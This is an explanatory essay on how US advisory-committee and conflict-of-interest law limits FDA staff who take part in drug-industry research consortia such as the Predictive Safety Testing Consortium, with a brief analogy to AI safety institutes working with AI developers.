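# Legal and ethical limits on a regulator's participation in industry consortia

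## Why do regulators take part in industry consortia, and what are the dangers?

Regulators sometimes do research with the companies they regulate. In medicine, they usually do this through a consortium, a continuing research collaboration among several organisations, including competing companies and a government body. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether drugs may be sold in the United States. *Scientific Public Private Partnerships and Consortia*, a page from the FDA's drug centre, lists more than 60 groups that include agency staff. The arrangement is awkward because the agency later rules on the products of the companies it works with. US law and government ethics rules therefore limit how its staff may take part. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI systems and develop methods for doing so, have begun to work with AI developers in similar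 groups and face much the same question about how their staff should take part.

### What companies want from the regulator

A drug company needs the FDA's consent at least twice. Before it gives a new compound to people, it must satisfy the agency that the trial will not expose them to unreasonable risk. Once the company believes it has enough evidence that the drug is safe and works, it files a new drug application for permission to sell it. According to the glossary in the Institute of Medicine's *Extending the Spectrum of Precompetitive Collaboration in Oncology Research* (2010), that application must contain chemical, pharmacological, medical and other data for the agency's reviewers.

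Part of this evidence comes from biomarkers, measurable characteristics of the body that indicate a normal process, a disease or a response to treatment. For example, doctors have long checked for kidney damage by measuring creatinine and urea nitrogen in the blood. *Why Medical Product Development Has Special Requirements* (Woosley, 2010) described these tests as 105 years old and noted that they miss subtle injury from drugs. In animal studies, a pathologist can examine the kidney under a microscope. *The Predictive Safety Testing Consortium* (Sauer, Walker and Porter, 2015) points out that this is rarely possible in human trials, so researchers depend on the markers. *Immunoaffinity proteomics for kidney injury biomarkers in male beagle dogs* (Naboulsi, Planatscher and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that a third of drug candidates fail on safety and that kidney injury accounts for 9%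 of those failures.

Suppose a company finds a protein in urine that rises days before creatinine does when the kidneys are injured. It can use the test privately to choose among compounds. But if it wants to show the FDA a normal reading as proof that a dose is safe, the agency's reviewers have only the company's word that the test works, and a rival may have sent them results from a different test for the same injury. The FDA's *Qualifying a Biomarker through the Biomarker Qualification Program* states that reviewers can still accept any biomarker within a single drug application. However, that acceptance generally covers only the one drug, and the company bears the whole cost of proving the test.

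The FDA's *About Biomarkers and Qualification* describes the alternative, qualification, as a formal decision, after a three-stage review, that developers may rely on a biomarker for a stated purpose in any drug programme. The benefit is what Sauer and colleagues call "regulatory certainty", the assurance that the authorities will accept a method, which only the regulator can give. Woosley described the aim of sharing research as a consensus between those who will use a method (industry) and those who will accept it (the FDA). Companies meeting without the FDA could secure only industry's agreement.

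They also want the regulator there early, while the studies are still being planned. Sauer and colleagues note that qualification requires much more proof than a scientific journal does, and a group that misjudges the FDA's standard can waste years. For example, one common deficiency that the FDA (2026) lists is proposing a biomarker that would help a company make internal decisions but would not help the agency make its own.

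The usual explanation for why competitors share such work is that it is precompetitive, meaning that the results help all participants and concern no single company's product. Safety testing fits this description fairly well, because patients, industry and regulators all lose when a drug fails late, as Goldman, Compton and Mittleman (2013) observe in *Public-private partnerships as driving forces in the quest for innovative medicines*. But the limits of the term are not fixed. Goldman and colleagues, who ran such partnerships, reported with approval that companies had stretched it to cover some late-stage trials of antibiotics.

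The FDA's drug centre says that reviewing drugs exposes gaps in the science that no single organisation can fill, and that its staff can keep a consortium focused on those gaps. Regulators also have a simpler reason to join. The National Academies described FDA scientists as stretched so thin that they struggled to interact with other scientists and add to their own knowledge, and a consortium gives an agency in that position an easy way to learn what the companies already know.

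### The Predictive Safety Testing Consortium

The FDA launched its Critical Path Initiative in 2004 to modernise how companies develop drugs and how the agency judges them. The Critical Path Institute (C-Path), a nonprofit in Tucson, Arizona, opened a year later to support the initiative, with the FDA as one of three founding partners. In March 2006 the agency published a list of 76 research priorities and, on the same day, announced C-Path's Predictive Safety Testing Consortium.

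As the consortium's convener, C-Path runs it and holds its money and contracts. Eight drug companies joined at the start. Drug Discovery Online's *FDA And The Critical Path Institute Announce Predictive Safety Testing Consortium* (2006), which carries the FDA's announcement, describes the procedure. Each company would disclose the details of its own tests for a given kind of injury, and another member would try them to see whether the results held up. C-Path would collect the findings and submit them to the FDA, which would write guidelines around the methods it judged reliable. The FDA was "not a member" and would assist "in an advisory capacity". European regulators took the same role, and Japanese regulators now have it too. According to the Pink Sheet's *Critical Path Consortium To Allow Patents But Preserve Access For Partners* (2006), members could patent what they developed together,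 provided they gave the other members access.

The kidney group went first. By Woosley's account, it had 23 new markers and excellent data on seven, which C-Path submitted jointly to the American and European agencies in June 2007. Both agencies qualified the seven in 2008 for use in laboratory studies, based on evidence from rats. In 2018 the FDA qualified a panel of six urine markers for early trials in healthy volunteers. The newest success is a liver enzyme, glutamate dehydrogenase. Muscle damage raises the standard liver markers but does not raise this enzyme. The FDA qualified it in November 2025, more than ten years after the first study, according to a lead researcher quoted by C-Path (2025).

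By 2015 the consortium had 18 corporate members. C-Path's *Predictive Safety Testing Consortium* now names five, including Roche and Genentech, which belong to the same group. Regulatory acceptance also does not seem easy to obtain. Friends of Cancer Research's *Modernizing the FDA Biomarker Qualification Program* (2026) reports that 61 biomarker programmes had entered the FDA's process by July 2025 and eight had reached qualification. In Europe, *Biomarkers in Medicines Development* counts 77 procedures between 2008 and 2020, nine of which ended in a qualification opinion. The working group behind the Friends of Cancer Research paper, most of it from industry, wants more predictable contact with the agency as a remedy. This pressure for more engagement makes the rules on engagement more important.

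### Four dangers, and the rules against them

Company and government scientists who meet for ten years to discuss one enzyme will come to know each other well. That familiarity creates much of the benefit of regulators taking part in consortia, and most of the risk.

**Secret advice.** The FDA said in 2006 that the consortium would let companies determine which of their tests "should be recommended by the FDA". That is close to a group of interested parties advising the government in private. By contrast, the charter of an official FDA committee on drug safety, archived in 2009, lets the Commissioner choose the members, provides for a consumer representative, and allows industry one member, who has no vote. When the agency's Science Board met in the spring of 2006, the FDA invited written submissions from anyone interested and set aside about an hour for the public to speak. In a consortium,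 company scientists do much of the work and no one has to let the public in. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA) is meant to address this danger by requiring groups that advise the executive branch to be open and balanced, although it does not cover every group that talks to an agency.

Regulators who take part in a consortium may have divided loyalties. An FDA scientist may own shares in a member company, or hope for a job there. If she joins the convener's board, she takes on a legal duty to act in the convener's interest, while her job is to act in the public's. Conflict-of-interest law deals with these cases. It bars federal employees from working on government matters in which they have a financial stake, and it treats the stakes of certain other people and organisations as the employee's own. It is much less useful against non-financial loyalties. A scientist who has spent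 years on a marker will want it to succeed, and she may be the colleague reviewers consult about it.

A regulator's informal remarks to a consortium can be taken as promises or can leak confidential information. Suppose an FDA adviser says on a working-group call that two more rat studies ought to be enough, and the companies pay for two. If the agency's reviewers then ask for a third, the companies will feel cheated, but if the reviewers give way to avoid a quarrel, a casual remark will have settled a regulatory question. The adviser could also give away a trade secret by commenting on how a competitor's compound behaved, because the FDA holds confidential files from many rival companies.

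Rules on what staff may say, and in what role, address both problems. The FDA's drug centre requires staff to get clearance before joining a consortium and asks the outside organisation to accept the centre's terms. It also keeps advice separate from decisions. The agency describes what it says in exploratory meetings on new methods as non-binding, and it grants qualification only in writing. The FDA's *Drug Development Tool Qualification Determination* (2025) for the liver enzyme is a signed letter dated 12 November 2025, on a package the agency received in December 2023.

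A regulator that needs companies' money, data or goodwill may grow reluctant to displease them. This can lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator favours the industry it regulates over the public out of self-interest, dependence or a shared outlook. The main legal defence is to limit what money an agency may accept from outside, from whom and for what purpose. (Companies pay for much of the FDA's drug review through user fees, but Congress set those up by statute.) These limits don't prevent dependence on data or goodwill. For example, members of the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium supplied data from more than 90 laboratory and animal studies and more than ten clinical ones, and the FDA could hardly have bought equivalent data itself.

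Sauer and colleagues, who worked for the consortium, offer a reason to worry less. They argue that when the FDA approves a drug, the company collects the profit while the agency takes on a risk to public health, but when it qualifies a safety test, everyone gains from safer and faster drug development, so the two sides can collaborate. This argument has considerable merit, but it depends on everyone wanting the same test. Companies will later use the test on their own drugs, so one that seldom raises an alarm would suit them better than it suits patients. This difference in interests would show in the choice of threshold or of the studies that count as proof.

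### Lawful and still open to distrust

A legal limit is a rule that someone can enforce, such as by striking down an agency's action in court or prosecuting an employee. An ethical limit is wider. A regulator crosses it when a fair-minded outsider who knew the facts would have reason to doubt the regulator's judgement, even if nobody has broken any rule. The two partly overlap, since government ethics rules sometimes require an employee to withdraw from a decision (recusal) because of appearances alone.

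The FDA helped to found C-Path. In 2025 C-Path reported that the FDA and its parent department supplied 56% of its funding, about $23.7 million, and that non-government sources supplied the other 44%, about $18.9 million. As of 2015, C-Path's Predictive Safety Testing Consortium was funded by an FDA grant, members' fees and contributions in kind. FDA scientists advise the consortium, and the FDA then rules on what it submits. This arrangement is public and not unlawful on its face, but an outsider might reasonably ask whether the agency can be a strict judge of a project that it helped to start, fund and advise. The worry is that the FDA may go easy on a project it has invested in, to the companies' benefit. This differs from the familiar worry about industry buying influence, because the government supplies the larger share of the money.

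Sauer and colleagues answer that regulators keep their "objective and independent assessment" when they review the data. The record gives this some support: eight of 61 programmes achieved qualification, and nearly two years passed between the liver package and the letter, which does not suggest favouritism. But these numbers are weaker evidence than they seem, because about half of the 61 had not got past the first stage, and a slow or severe process can still apply the wrong standard. Outsiders can check some of this because the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 requires the FDA to post summaries of submissions and its written determinations. They have much less information about the years of working-group discussion before a submission, when companies and regulators work out together what evidence will be enough.

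## When does a consortium become a federal advisory committee?

The Federal Advisory Committee Act applies to a group in full or not at all. The General Services Administration (GSA) oversees advisory committees across the US government, and under its *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2001), a group outside the Act's definition of an advisory committee is exempt from every requirement. A drug safety consortium with FDA advisers must let outsiders attend most meetings and read its papers if the Act applies, but can otherwise do all its work in private.

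Congress passed the Act in 1972 because advisory groups had multiplied and followed no common rules. *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, a Congressional Research Service overview (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024), quotes a Senate report from that year warning that, without public scrutiny, advisers could influence officials in ways that did not serve the public. Agencies reported 1,021 committees under the Act in fiscal year 2023, 264 of them in the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department.

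### The definition

The definition now stands in chapter 10 of the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* (2024). A consortium is an advisory committee if it meets four conditions and no exemption applies:

- It is a committee, board, panel, task force or "other similar group", or a subgroup of one. The name makes no difference.
- At least one member is not a full-time or permanent part-time federal employee.
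- Congress established it by statute, or the President or an agency established or "utilized" it.
- The purpose is to obtain advice or recommendations for the President or for federal agencies or officers.

Almost any consortium of companies and regulators has non-federal members, so the outcome of a lawsuit tends to depend on whether an agency established or utilized the group, and whether it did so to get advice.

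The exemptions are mostly irrelevant to drug research. They cover the Central Intelligence Agency, the Federal Reserve, some intelligence committees, state and local bodies, and committees of two national academies. But Congress can also exempt a single group by name. Stuessy and Marchsteiner give the example of a partnership of health plans, government agencies and anti-fraud organisations that looks for health care fraud. The partnership is similar in form to a research consortium, and its exemption suggests Congress thought the Act might otherwise apply to it.

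Much of a consortium's work happens in subgroups, which the statute includes in its definition of an advisory committee. GSA's current rules, published online in the eCFR as *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), generally exclude a subcommittee that reports only to its parent committee. But a subcommittee must meet in public like any other committee if it advises an agency directly or if the parent adopts its advice without further discussion. An agency therefore can't avoid open meetings by chartering a formal committee and taking its advice from a private working group under it.

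### What the Act requires

An agency with an advisory committee takes on these duties under the statute and GSA's rules:

- **Charter.** The committee cannot meet until the agency has filed a charter with Congress, GSA and others, stating its purpose, costs and membership. If the agency is creating the committee by choice, its head must also explain in writing why the committee is essential and why the advice is not available elsewhere. The committee normally expires after two years unless the agency renews it.
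- **Balance.** Members must represent a fair balance of viewpoints for the committee's task. The agency must also have procedures to stop any special interest, or the agency itself, from improperly influencing the advice.
- **Notice.** The agency announces each meeting in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, at least seven days ahead.
- **Open meetings.** The U.S. Code's *Advisory committee procedures* (2022) opens each meeting to the public. Anyone may submit a written statement, and the agency decides whether visitors may speak.
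- **Minutes.** The committee keeps detailed minutes of who attended and what they discussed, and the chair certifies them within 90 days.
- **Records.** The public can see the committee's papers without making a freedom of information request, although the agency may withhold what the Freedom of Information Act protects.
- **A federal officer.** A government employee calls or approves every meeting, approves the agenda, attends throughout and may end the meeting.

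The committee may only advise, and officials make the decisions.

Some of these requirements would disrupt a drug consortium less than they might seem to. An agency head can close a meeting for a reason allowed by federal open-meetings law, such as protecting trade secrets. She has to give the reason in writing, and the committee still has to keep minutes and publish a yearly summary. Members may also meet privately to gather information, do research and analyse facts, as long as they don't deliberate. The companies could therefore go on comparing rat kidneys in private, but they would normally have to discuss what to recommend to the FDA in public.

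The balance requirement would probably change a consortium more. A committee of eight companies, with no patients or independent toxicologists, would be poorly balanced for advising on how much kidney damage a safety test may miss.

### Who formed the group, and who runs it

In *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989), the Supreme Court held that an agency does not "utilize" every group whose advice it takes, even though the word's ordinary meaning would include them all. The Justice Department regularly asked a committee of the American Bar Association, a private body of lawyers, for its opinion of possible federal judges. The plaintiffs, including the campaign group Public Citizen, wanted the names of the candidates and the committee's reports and minutes. They accepted that the government had not established the committee but argued that the government utilized it.

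The Court held that the Act did not apply. Justice Brennan wrote for the majority that a literal reading would extend the Act to any formal organisation whose advice the President or an agency sought. Under that reading, a President would need to file a charter before asking a civil rights group about an appointment. Brennan concluded from the Act's history that Congress had wanted to add to the Act's coverage only a limited class of groups with close ties to the government. The narrow reading also let the Court avoid a constitutional question about the President's power to nominate judges.

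The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, then applied this to a group that advised the FDA. In 1988 the agency hired a federation of biomedical societies to advise it on food and cosmetics safety. The federation offered to do so through expert panels. The FDA then issued a work order for a panel on emerging food safety problems, and the federation chose seven experts. A trade newspaper and two consumer groups sued for access, and a trial judge ruled for them because the FDA's contract required the panel and the agency wanted its advice.

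In *Food Chemical News v. Young*, Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg (1990) reversed that ruling. The federation had proposed the panel, picked its members, set its agenda and scheduled its meetings, and would have reviewed the panel's work and written the final report. Ginsburg read the law to mean that an agency "establishes" a group by forming it, and "utilizes" a private group only if the group is so closely tied to the agency that officials can strictly manage it. The FDA had paid for the advice, specified the subject and described the kinds of expert it wanted, but this did not meet either test.

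Agency staff can even be members of a group without bringing it under the Act. The D.C. Circuit held in 1994 that the Justice Department did not "utilize" a working group of the US Sentencing Commission on which it had two members, because the term requires something close to actual management or control. By itself, an FDA scientist's seat in a consortium's working group is therefore weak evidence that the Act applies.

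Henderson and Williams (1999), in *Byrd v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, disagreed about a panel over which an agency had much more power. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had updated its report on whether benzene causes cancer, and it hired a consulting firm to recruit experts to review the draft. The EPA sent the firm a list of 24 scientists. The firm chose four of them and added two from its own files. The contract gave the EPA final approval of the panel. The agency also wrote the questions, briefed the experts by telephone and sent staff who took part in the public meeting. The firm ran the meeting, paid the experts and wrote the panel's report. Daniel Byrd, a toxicologist, asked three times for the notes the experts had prepared before the meeting, but he got them four months after it, when they were of little use to him.

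Judge Henderson, for the majority, held that the Act did not apply. The EPA had accepted the firm's choices unchanged, and she judged the agency by what it did rather than what its contract allowed. In her view, even significant influence over a panel was not control. She added that the result might have been different if the EPA had used its powers over the selection.

Judge Williams thought that the case was close but that the veto was decisive. A contractor who knows that the client can reject a name will avoid names the client would reject, just as a President considers the Senate before nominating a judge. This description of how contractors behave is hard to fault. The majority's approach also gives an agency an odd incentive to keep a veto in the contract but never use it, since the agency can then benefit from the contractor's caution while staying outside the Act.

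In one situation, a group could be a federal advisory committee even though no agency controlled it. The National Academy of Sciences, which Congress chartered in 1863, had a committee revising a guide to the care of laboratory animals. Officials attended the first meeting and suggested topics, but the Academy's confidentiality rules kept them out of later discussions. Animal welfare groups sued when the committee refused to let them attend. In *Animal Legal Defense Fund, Inc. v. Shalala* (1997), Judge Silberman accepted that no agency controlled the committee but held that the health department "utilized" it, because the department relied on the guide and the Academy was "quasi-public". By this he meant that the government had created the Academy to get advice and paid for the work.

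Congress overturned the result within the year. According to *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, a guide from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), the House passed an amendment on 9 November 1997, the day its sponsor introduced it. The Senate followed four days later, and the amendment became law on 17 December. When an academy committee prepares advice under an agreement with an agency, the agency may now use that advice only if no agency managed or controlled the committee and the academy certifies that it followed a separate, shorter set of requirements.

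But the amendment names only the National Academy of Sciences and the National Academy of Public Administration. In 1999 the D.C. Circuit still treated the quasi-public test as good law, but found it irrelevant to the benzene panel because the government had not helped create the consulting firm. A convener such as C-Path, which the FDA helped found and fund, could not dismiss the test so easily, although it could argue that its founders set it up to do research and not to advise the government. GSA's current definition of "utilized by" mentions only actual management or control, which helps such a convener somewhat, but a court could still apply the older test.

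### Whose advice, and whose committee

Even a group that the government plainly established is outside the Act if its advice is for someone other than the government. In the early 1990s a federal health research agency appointed 23 experts and consumers to write a guideline for doctors on lower back pain. Sofamor Danek, which made devices for back surgery, declined an invitation to give the panel information and later sued to stop the government from distributing the guideline or relying on it. The company argued that the panel was advising the government because Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, would use the guideline to decide what to pay for.

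Judge Rogers (1995) rejected this argument in *Sofamor Danek Group, Incorporated v. Gaus*. Under the law that created the panels, their purpose was to help doctors, and nobody in the health department could change or veto a guideline. Medicare might choose to consult the guideline later, but that did not make it advice to the government. Sofamor Danek objected that any agency could now escape the Act by announcing a different purpose for its committee. Rogers answered that Congress had stated this panel's purpose, and that Congress has no reason to disguise its intentions because it can exempt any committee it likes. An agency cannot grant itself an exemption, so a court might distrust its account of a committee's purpose.

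This makes the case less useful to a drug consortium than it first appears. Companies use the safety tests they develop together, so in that sense the work is for them, but they also want the FDA to accept the tests. If the FDA had founded such a group on its own initiative, it would struggle to persuade a court that the advice was not meant for the agency.

A group is also exempt if all its members are federal employees, so it matters who counts as a member. In 2001 President George W. Bush set up a group under Vice President Dick Cheney to draft an energy policy and appointed only federal officials to it. Judicial Watch, a conservative legal group, and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, alleged that energy lobbyists had taken part so fully that they were members in practice. The full D.C. Circuit ordered their claims dismissed in *In re Cheney* (2005), holding that an outsider is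 a member only if he has a vote or, where the group acts by consensus, a veto. Attending regularly and being very persuasive do not make him a member.

The court read the Act narrowly because a broader reading would have intruded on the President's freedom to consult whom he likes. That concern is weaker for an agency like the FDA, so the rule may not protect it as firmly. If it does, the FDA could avoid the Act by forming a working group of its own staff and inviting company scientists to every session without giving them a vote. This would not work if the group decided by consensus and the companies could block a conclusion. Scientists who need to agree on a method are likely to work that way.

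### Individual advice and exchanges of fact

GSA's rules also list activities that are outside the Act. In April 2025, GSA announced that it would revise a rule it had issued only a year earlier (*Federal Management Regulation; Federal Advisory Committee Management; Planned Revision*, 2025). The revised rule took effect on 16 December 2025. GSA's *Aligning the Federal Management Regulation (FMR) With the Administration's Deregulatory Priorities* (2025) gives little reason for the changes to the committee rules beyond streamlining, removing unnecessary language and making committees more accountable.

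Several of the list's 14 exclusions could apply to a consortium. They cover groups that private bodies create and the executive branch does not manage or control, groups whose attendees give an official their individual advice, and groups that meet to exchange facts or information with an official. Another exclusion covers meetings at which an agency gives its own views to the private sector or helps it to develop guidance for itself. Much of what an FDA adviser does in a working group fits this description. When she tells eight companies what sort of evidence reviewers usually want, she is advising industry on the government's behalf, and the Act concerns advice to the government.

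Individual advice can include the views of an organisation. Earlier GSA guidance, which FindLaw reproduces, allowed each representative at a meeting to advise on behalf of a whole organisation, provided the agency did not manage or control that organisation. Eight company scientists could therefore each give the FDA their company's opinion. Under the wording in the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), the test was whether the official wanted advice from the attendees individually or from the group as a whole.

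A group that meets with an agency repeatedly has a weaker claim to be only sharing its views. *Activities Not covered by FACA* (2011), an archived checklist, exempted meetings that a group requests to express its opinion, but warned against using such meetings repeatedly or as a preferred source of advice. GSA's current list similarly exempts meetings with small groups of experts that do not involve "regular meetings and collective recommendations". A consortium working group that meets every month and submits a joint report involves both.

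A recent case tested the scope of the exception for exchanging facts. In 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright assembled a five-person Climate Working Group to write a report on climate science. The EPA relied on the report when it proposed to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public. The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued in August, alleging that Wright had picked five sceptics and ignored the Act. The government replied that the group had merely exchanged facts and information with officials.

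The Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright* (2025) summarises the rulings of the federal trial court in Massachusetts. On 17 September 2025 the court found that the exception did not apply. The members had revised a draft once in response to official comments, unlike the long exchanges between loosely defined groups that other courts had exempted. The court also found that the report was more than a literature review, since no reasonable jury could deny that it gave advice on climate policy. On 30 January 2026 the court entered a judgment declaring that the Act had applied to the group.

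The plaintiffs had asked the court to set aside the government's actions that used the group's work, but they got much less. In September the court refused to order immediate release of the records, even though the plaintiffs wanted them for their comments on the EPA's proposal. It ordered the Energy Department and the other defendants to produce them in December, and by the end of January it was satisfied that disclosure had cured the injury.

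Enforcement is generally this modest. ACUS notes that most plaintiffs rely on the general statute for challenging agency action, because it is an open question whether the Advisory Committee Act lets private parties sue. *Byrd* did confirm that being refused timely access to committee papers counts as an injury for standing to sue. An agency whose consortium violates the Act is thus more likely to face a demand for ten years of minutes and emails than to lose the research. Such a demand would still alarm companies that had shared unpublished data on their compounds.

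### An eight-company consortium

Suppose eight drug companies want a better urine test for kidney damage. A private nonprofit founds a consortium for them, picks the members and sets the agenda. It sends the results to the companies and, when the results are good enough, asks the FDA to qualify the test. An FDA scientist attends the meetings and comments. The Act almost certainly does not apply, because the FDA neither formed the consortium nor runs it. Each row of the table except the last changes one fact in this example.

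| Change | Does the Act apply? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The FDA founds the group to learn which tests it should accept | Almost certainly | The agency has established a group to obtain advice |
| Congress creates the nonprofit that founds the group | Uncertain | Silberman's quasi-public test may apply, but GSA's definition omits it |
| The FDA suggests companies and the nonprofit chooses | Probably not | The EPA did this with the benzene panel |
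| The FDA rejects two of the nonprofit's choices | Uncertain | Henderson left open what happens when an agency uses its veto |
| The FDA writes the questions for the group to answer | Probably not | The EPA did this too |
| The FDA scientist calls the meetings, fixes the agenda and takes the chair | Probably | This comes close to actual management of the group |
| The nonprofit sends the FDA a joint recommendation on which tests to accept | Probably not | The group gives advice, but a private body still forms and runs it |
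| The FDA founds the group, but only the companies receive the results | Probably not | The advice is not for the government, if a court believes the FDA about the purpose |

Who receives the advice matters mainly when the agency founded or controls the group. An agency that sets up its own consortium, as NIST did for AI safety, has to rely heavily on the argument that the members are not there to advise it. A private consortium can send the FDA recommendations every week without the Act applying, as long as the FDA takes no part in managing the consortium.

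If the FDA did found the group, it could still ask each of the eight companies separately for its kidney data and draw its own conclusions. According to the General Services Administration's *When is Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) Applicable?*, an official who asks companies about their individual experiences is outside the Act, but he comes under it if he forms a committee of senior executives who meet, deliberate and advise him. Eight separate conversations, however, would not produce the agreement among rivals on a single method that the FDA and the companies set out to get.

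The row about the chair shows that the controls the Act requires over an advisory committee can also help turn a private consortium into one. Once the Act applies, a federal officer must approve the meetings and the agenda and be able to end a session. If an FDA employee takes the same powers over a private consortium, that is evidence that the agency manages it. If the FDA worries that companies are steering the kidney group toward an insensitive test, the more firmly it steps in, the more likely it is to turn the group into an advisory committee that has no charter and has never met in public. A cautious agency lawyer would therefore advise the FDA's scientists to hold back, which would leave the companies with more control.

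A group's status can also change over time. Silberman observed that if an agency took over the management of a private committee, the Act would begin to apply. This can happen gradually and without announcement. An FDA scientist who began by answering a consortium's questions may, years later, be deciding which study comes next. None of the decisions above concerned a research consortium of this kind, so it is unclear when a court would find that advice had become management.

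### An easy way round?

The courts have arguably made the Act easy to avoid. An agency that wants expert advice in private can hire a contractor or work with a nonprofit, suggest some of the experts, write the questions and send staff to the meeting. It gets much the same advice from much the same people, but the public loses access. In *Byrd*, the EPA's lawyer conceded that contractors might run more reviews without following the Act, and Williams concluded that this was the agency's continuing policy.

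The text of the Act favours the critics too. Justice Kennedy and two colleagues agreed with the outcome in *Public Citizen* but thought the plain meaning of "utilized" covered the lawyers' committee. They would have held that Congress could not constitutionally regulate this part of the President's choice of judges. Silberman, who had to apply the majority's decision, remarked that the Court never explained why the Justice Department's use of the committee differed from its use of one the government had formed. Byrd could also cite a Senate report that described the Act as covering groups an officer brings together "by contract or other arrangement".

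The courts gave several reasons for reading the Act narrowly. The strongest is Brennan's point about breadth, because an agency that needed a charter for every conversation with an organised group would soon stop having those conversations. The final report of the House and Senate negotiators is also evidence that Congress did not want a broad reading, since it stated that the Act does not apply to organisations with federal contracts. Ginsburg added that federal purchasing rules already address waste by contractors and conflicts of interest that might bias their work. The D.C. Circuit has also suggested that it might act against an obvious sham, such as an intermediary that rubber-stamps a panel's advice and passes it on.

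These reasons are much more convincing for some groups than for others. Brennan was thinking of a President consulting an independent organisation, and it would be absurd to require a charter for that. A consortium that spends a decade working with the same regulators on the evidence for a decision they will later make is much closer to the committees Congress was worried about in 1972. Ginsburg's point about purchasing rules does not apply to a consortium that runs on company fees and a government grant, because those rules cover services an agency buys under contract. Such a group can therefore be free of both the Advisory Committee Act and the safeguards that were supposed to make the Act unnecessary.

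Applying the whole Act to every consortium would not work well either. The FDA would have to justify each group as essential, renew it every two years and choose a balanced membership for work that the companies are largely doing with their own staff and samples. Many companies would probably decline to join. In the 1997 amendment, Congress wrote an intermediate rule for the academies. They must meet certain standards before an agency uses their advice, but they keep control of their committees. Congress has not written a similar rule for research consortia.

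## What do conflict-of-interest laws forbid a regulator's employee to do in a consortium?

Conflict-of-interest law regulates individual federal employees, so it applies to an FDA scientist in a consortium whether or not the Advisory Committee Act covers the group. The main rule, section 208 of the federal criminal code (*Acts affecting a personal financial interest*), makes it a crime for an executive branch employee to take part, in her official role, in a government matter in which she has a financial interest. The maximum prison term is one year, or five years for a wilful violation.

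Prosecutors seldom use section 208. TRAC, a research group that compiles federal enforcement data, lists two prosecutions under it in fiscal year 2026. The statute probably has more effect when an employee asks her agency's ethics official whether she may accept an assignment. The *Standards of Ethical Conduct for Employees of the Executive Branch*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, bar an agency from disciplining an employee for breaking the conduct rules if she disclosed all the facts and followed that official's advice in good faith. But the advice cannot guarantee that she won't be prosecuted, so a cautious official has good reason to say no in a doubtful case.

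### How section 208 works

Suppose an FDA toxicologist advises a consortium on kidney tests, and her husband owns shares in a member company. Section 208 applies only if she participates "personally and substantially" in her government role. Under the statute, participation includes recommending, advising and investigating as well as deciding, so she is not exempt just because other FDA staff will rule on the test.

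The prohibition applies only if her work also concerns a "particular matter". In draft guidance for its advisory committees, the FDA (2007) defined this as a matter focused on specific persons or on a discrete and identifiable class of persons. It does not include broad policy that affects a large and diverse group. A request to qualify one kidney test is probably a particular matter, because the drug companies that would use the test are an identifiable class. A seminar on the future of toxicology would not be one.

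The employee must also know that she has a financial interest in the matter, either her own or an imputed one, which is someone else's interest that the law treats as hers. The Office of Government Ethics, which sets conduct rules for the executive branch, summarises whose interests are imputed in *18 U.S.C. § 208*. The list includes her spouse, so the husband's shares count as the toxicologist's own. It also includes her minor children, her business partner, any organisation she serves as an officer, director, trustee, general partner or employee, and anyone with whom she is negotiating for a job or has arranged one.

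Finally, the matter must have a direct and predictable effect on that stake. The FDA's guidance describes this as a close causal link and a real possibility of gain or loss, however small the amount. When a committee considers a new drug, for example, the FDA looks for members' ties to the drug's maker and to the makers of closely competing drugs. It would ordinarily ignore a grant to a member's university for research on an unrelated product.

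The last requirement makes section 208 fairly weak in precompetitive research. If the toxicologist advised on whether to approve a drug made by her husband's company, the effect on his shares would be obvious. If she advises a working group on how many rat studies a urine marker needs, his shares gain only if the studies succeed, the FDA qualifies the marker, and the company then saves money by using it. An ethics official could reasonably call that gain speculative. The official might decide differently if the company held a patent on the marker, as the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium's rules allow.

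The FDA avoids most of these arguments by restricting what its staff can own. Its supplementary ethics rule, 5 CFR 5501.104, bars regular employees, their spouses and their minor children from holding a financial interest in a "significantly regulated" organisation, which generally means one that earns at least a tenth of its sales from products the FDA regulates. Staff whose jobs do not require financial disclosure reports may keep small holdings. The toxicologist's husband would probably have to sell his shares whatever she worked on.

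An agency can also waive section 208 for a regular employee if it decides that her interest is not substantial enough to affect the integrity of her work. The Office of Government Ethics can exempt a whole class of interests that it considers too remote or inconsequential, and it used this power to address a problem with nonprofit boards.

### Serving on the convener's board

Federal agencies have long assigned employees to the boards of scientific societies and other nonprofits as part of their government jobs, which lawyers call service in an official capacity. Until 1996, neither the Office of Government Ethics nor the agencies involved thought section 208 prohibited this, according to the office's *Government Employees Serving in Official Capacity in Nonprofit Organizations* (2013).

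That year the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) asked the Justice Department whether FBI staff could serve on such boards. The department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, replied that they generally could not. Its opinion, *Service on the Board of Directors of Non-Federal Entities* (1996), starts from a director's fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act in the organisation's interest, which may conflict with her loyalty to the government. The office had concluded in 1994 that an official who was also a director could not work on government matters affecting the organisation's finances. It now added that when an agency assigns an employee to a board, the board's meetings are government work, so if she votes on the organisation's budget, she takes official action affecting finances that the law treats as her own.

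Most of what a board does affects the organisation's money, so the opinion made it almost impossible for an employee to serve on one in her official capacity without special permission. She needed a statute authorising the service, an individual waiver, or, in states that allowed it, a release from her fiduciary duty to the organisation.

Some agencies granted waivers, but others were uneasy about waiving a criminal statute and refused, so employees of two agencies could get opposite answers about the same society. Some employees could serve only in a private capacity, which also caused confusion. A government scientist on the board of a body concerned with her official subject will struggle to convince people that she is not speaking for her agency. PEER (2011), an advocacy group for public employees, complained that some agencies even kept their staff off the boards of homeowners' associations.

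In 2006 the Office of Government Ethics asked Congress to amend section 208. Congress did not, and the office issued its own exemption, 5 CFR 2640.203(m), which took effect on 5 April 2013. An employee may now take part in a matter that affects the finances of a nonprofit if she serves, or has arranged to serve, as its officer, director or trustee "solely in an official capacity".

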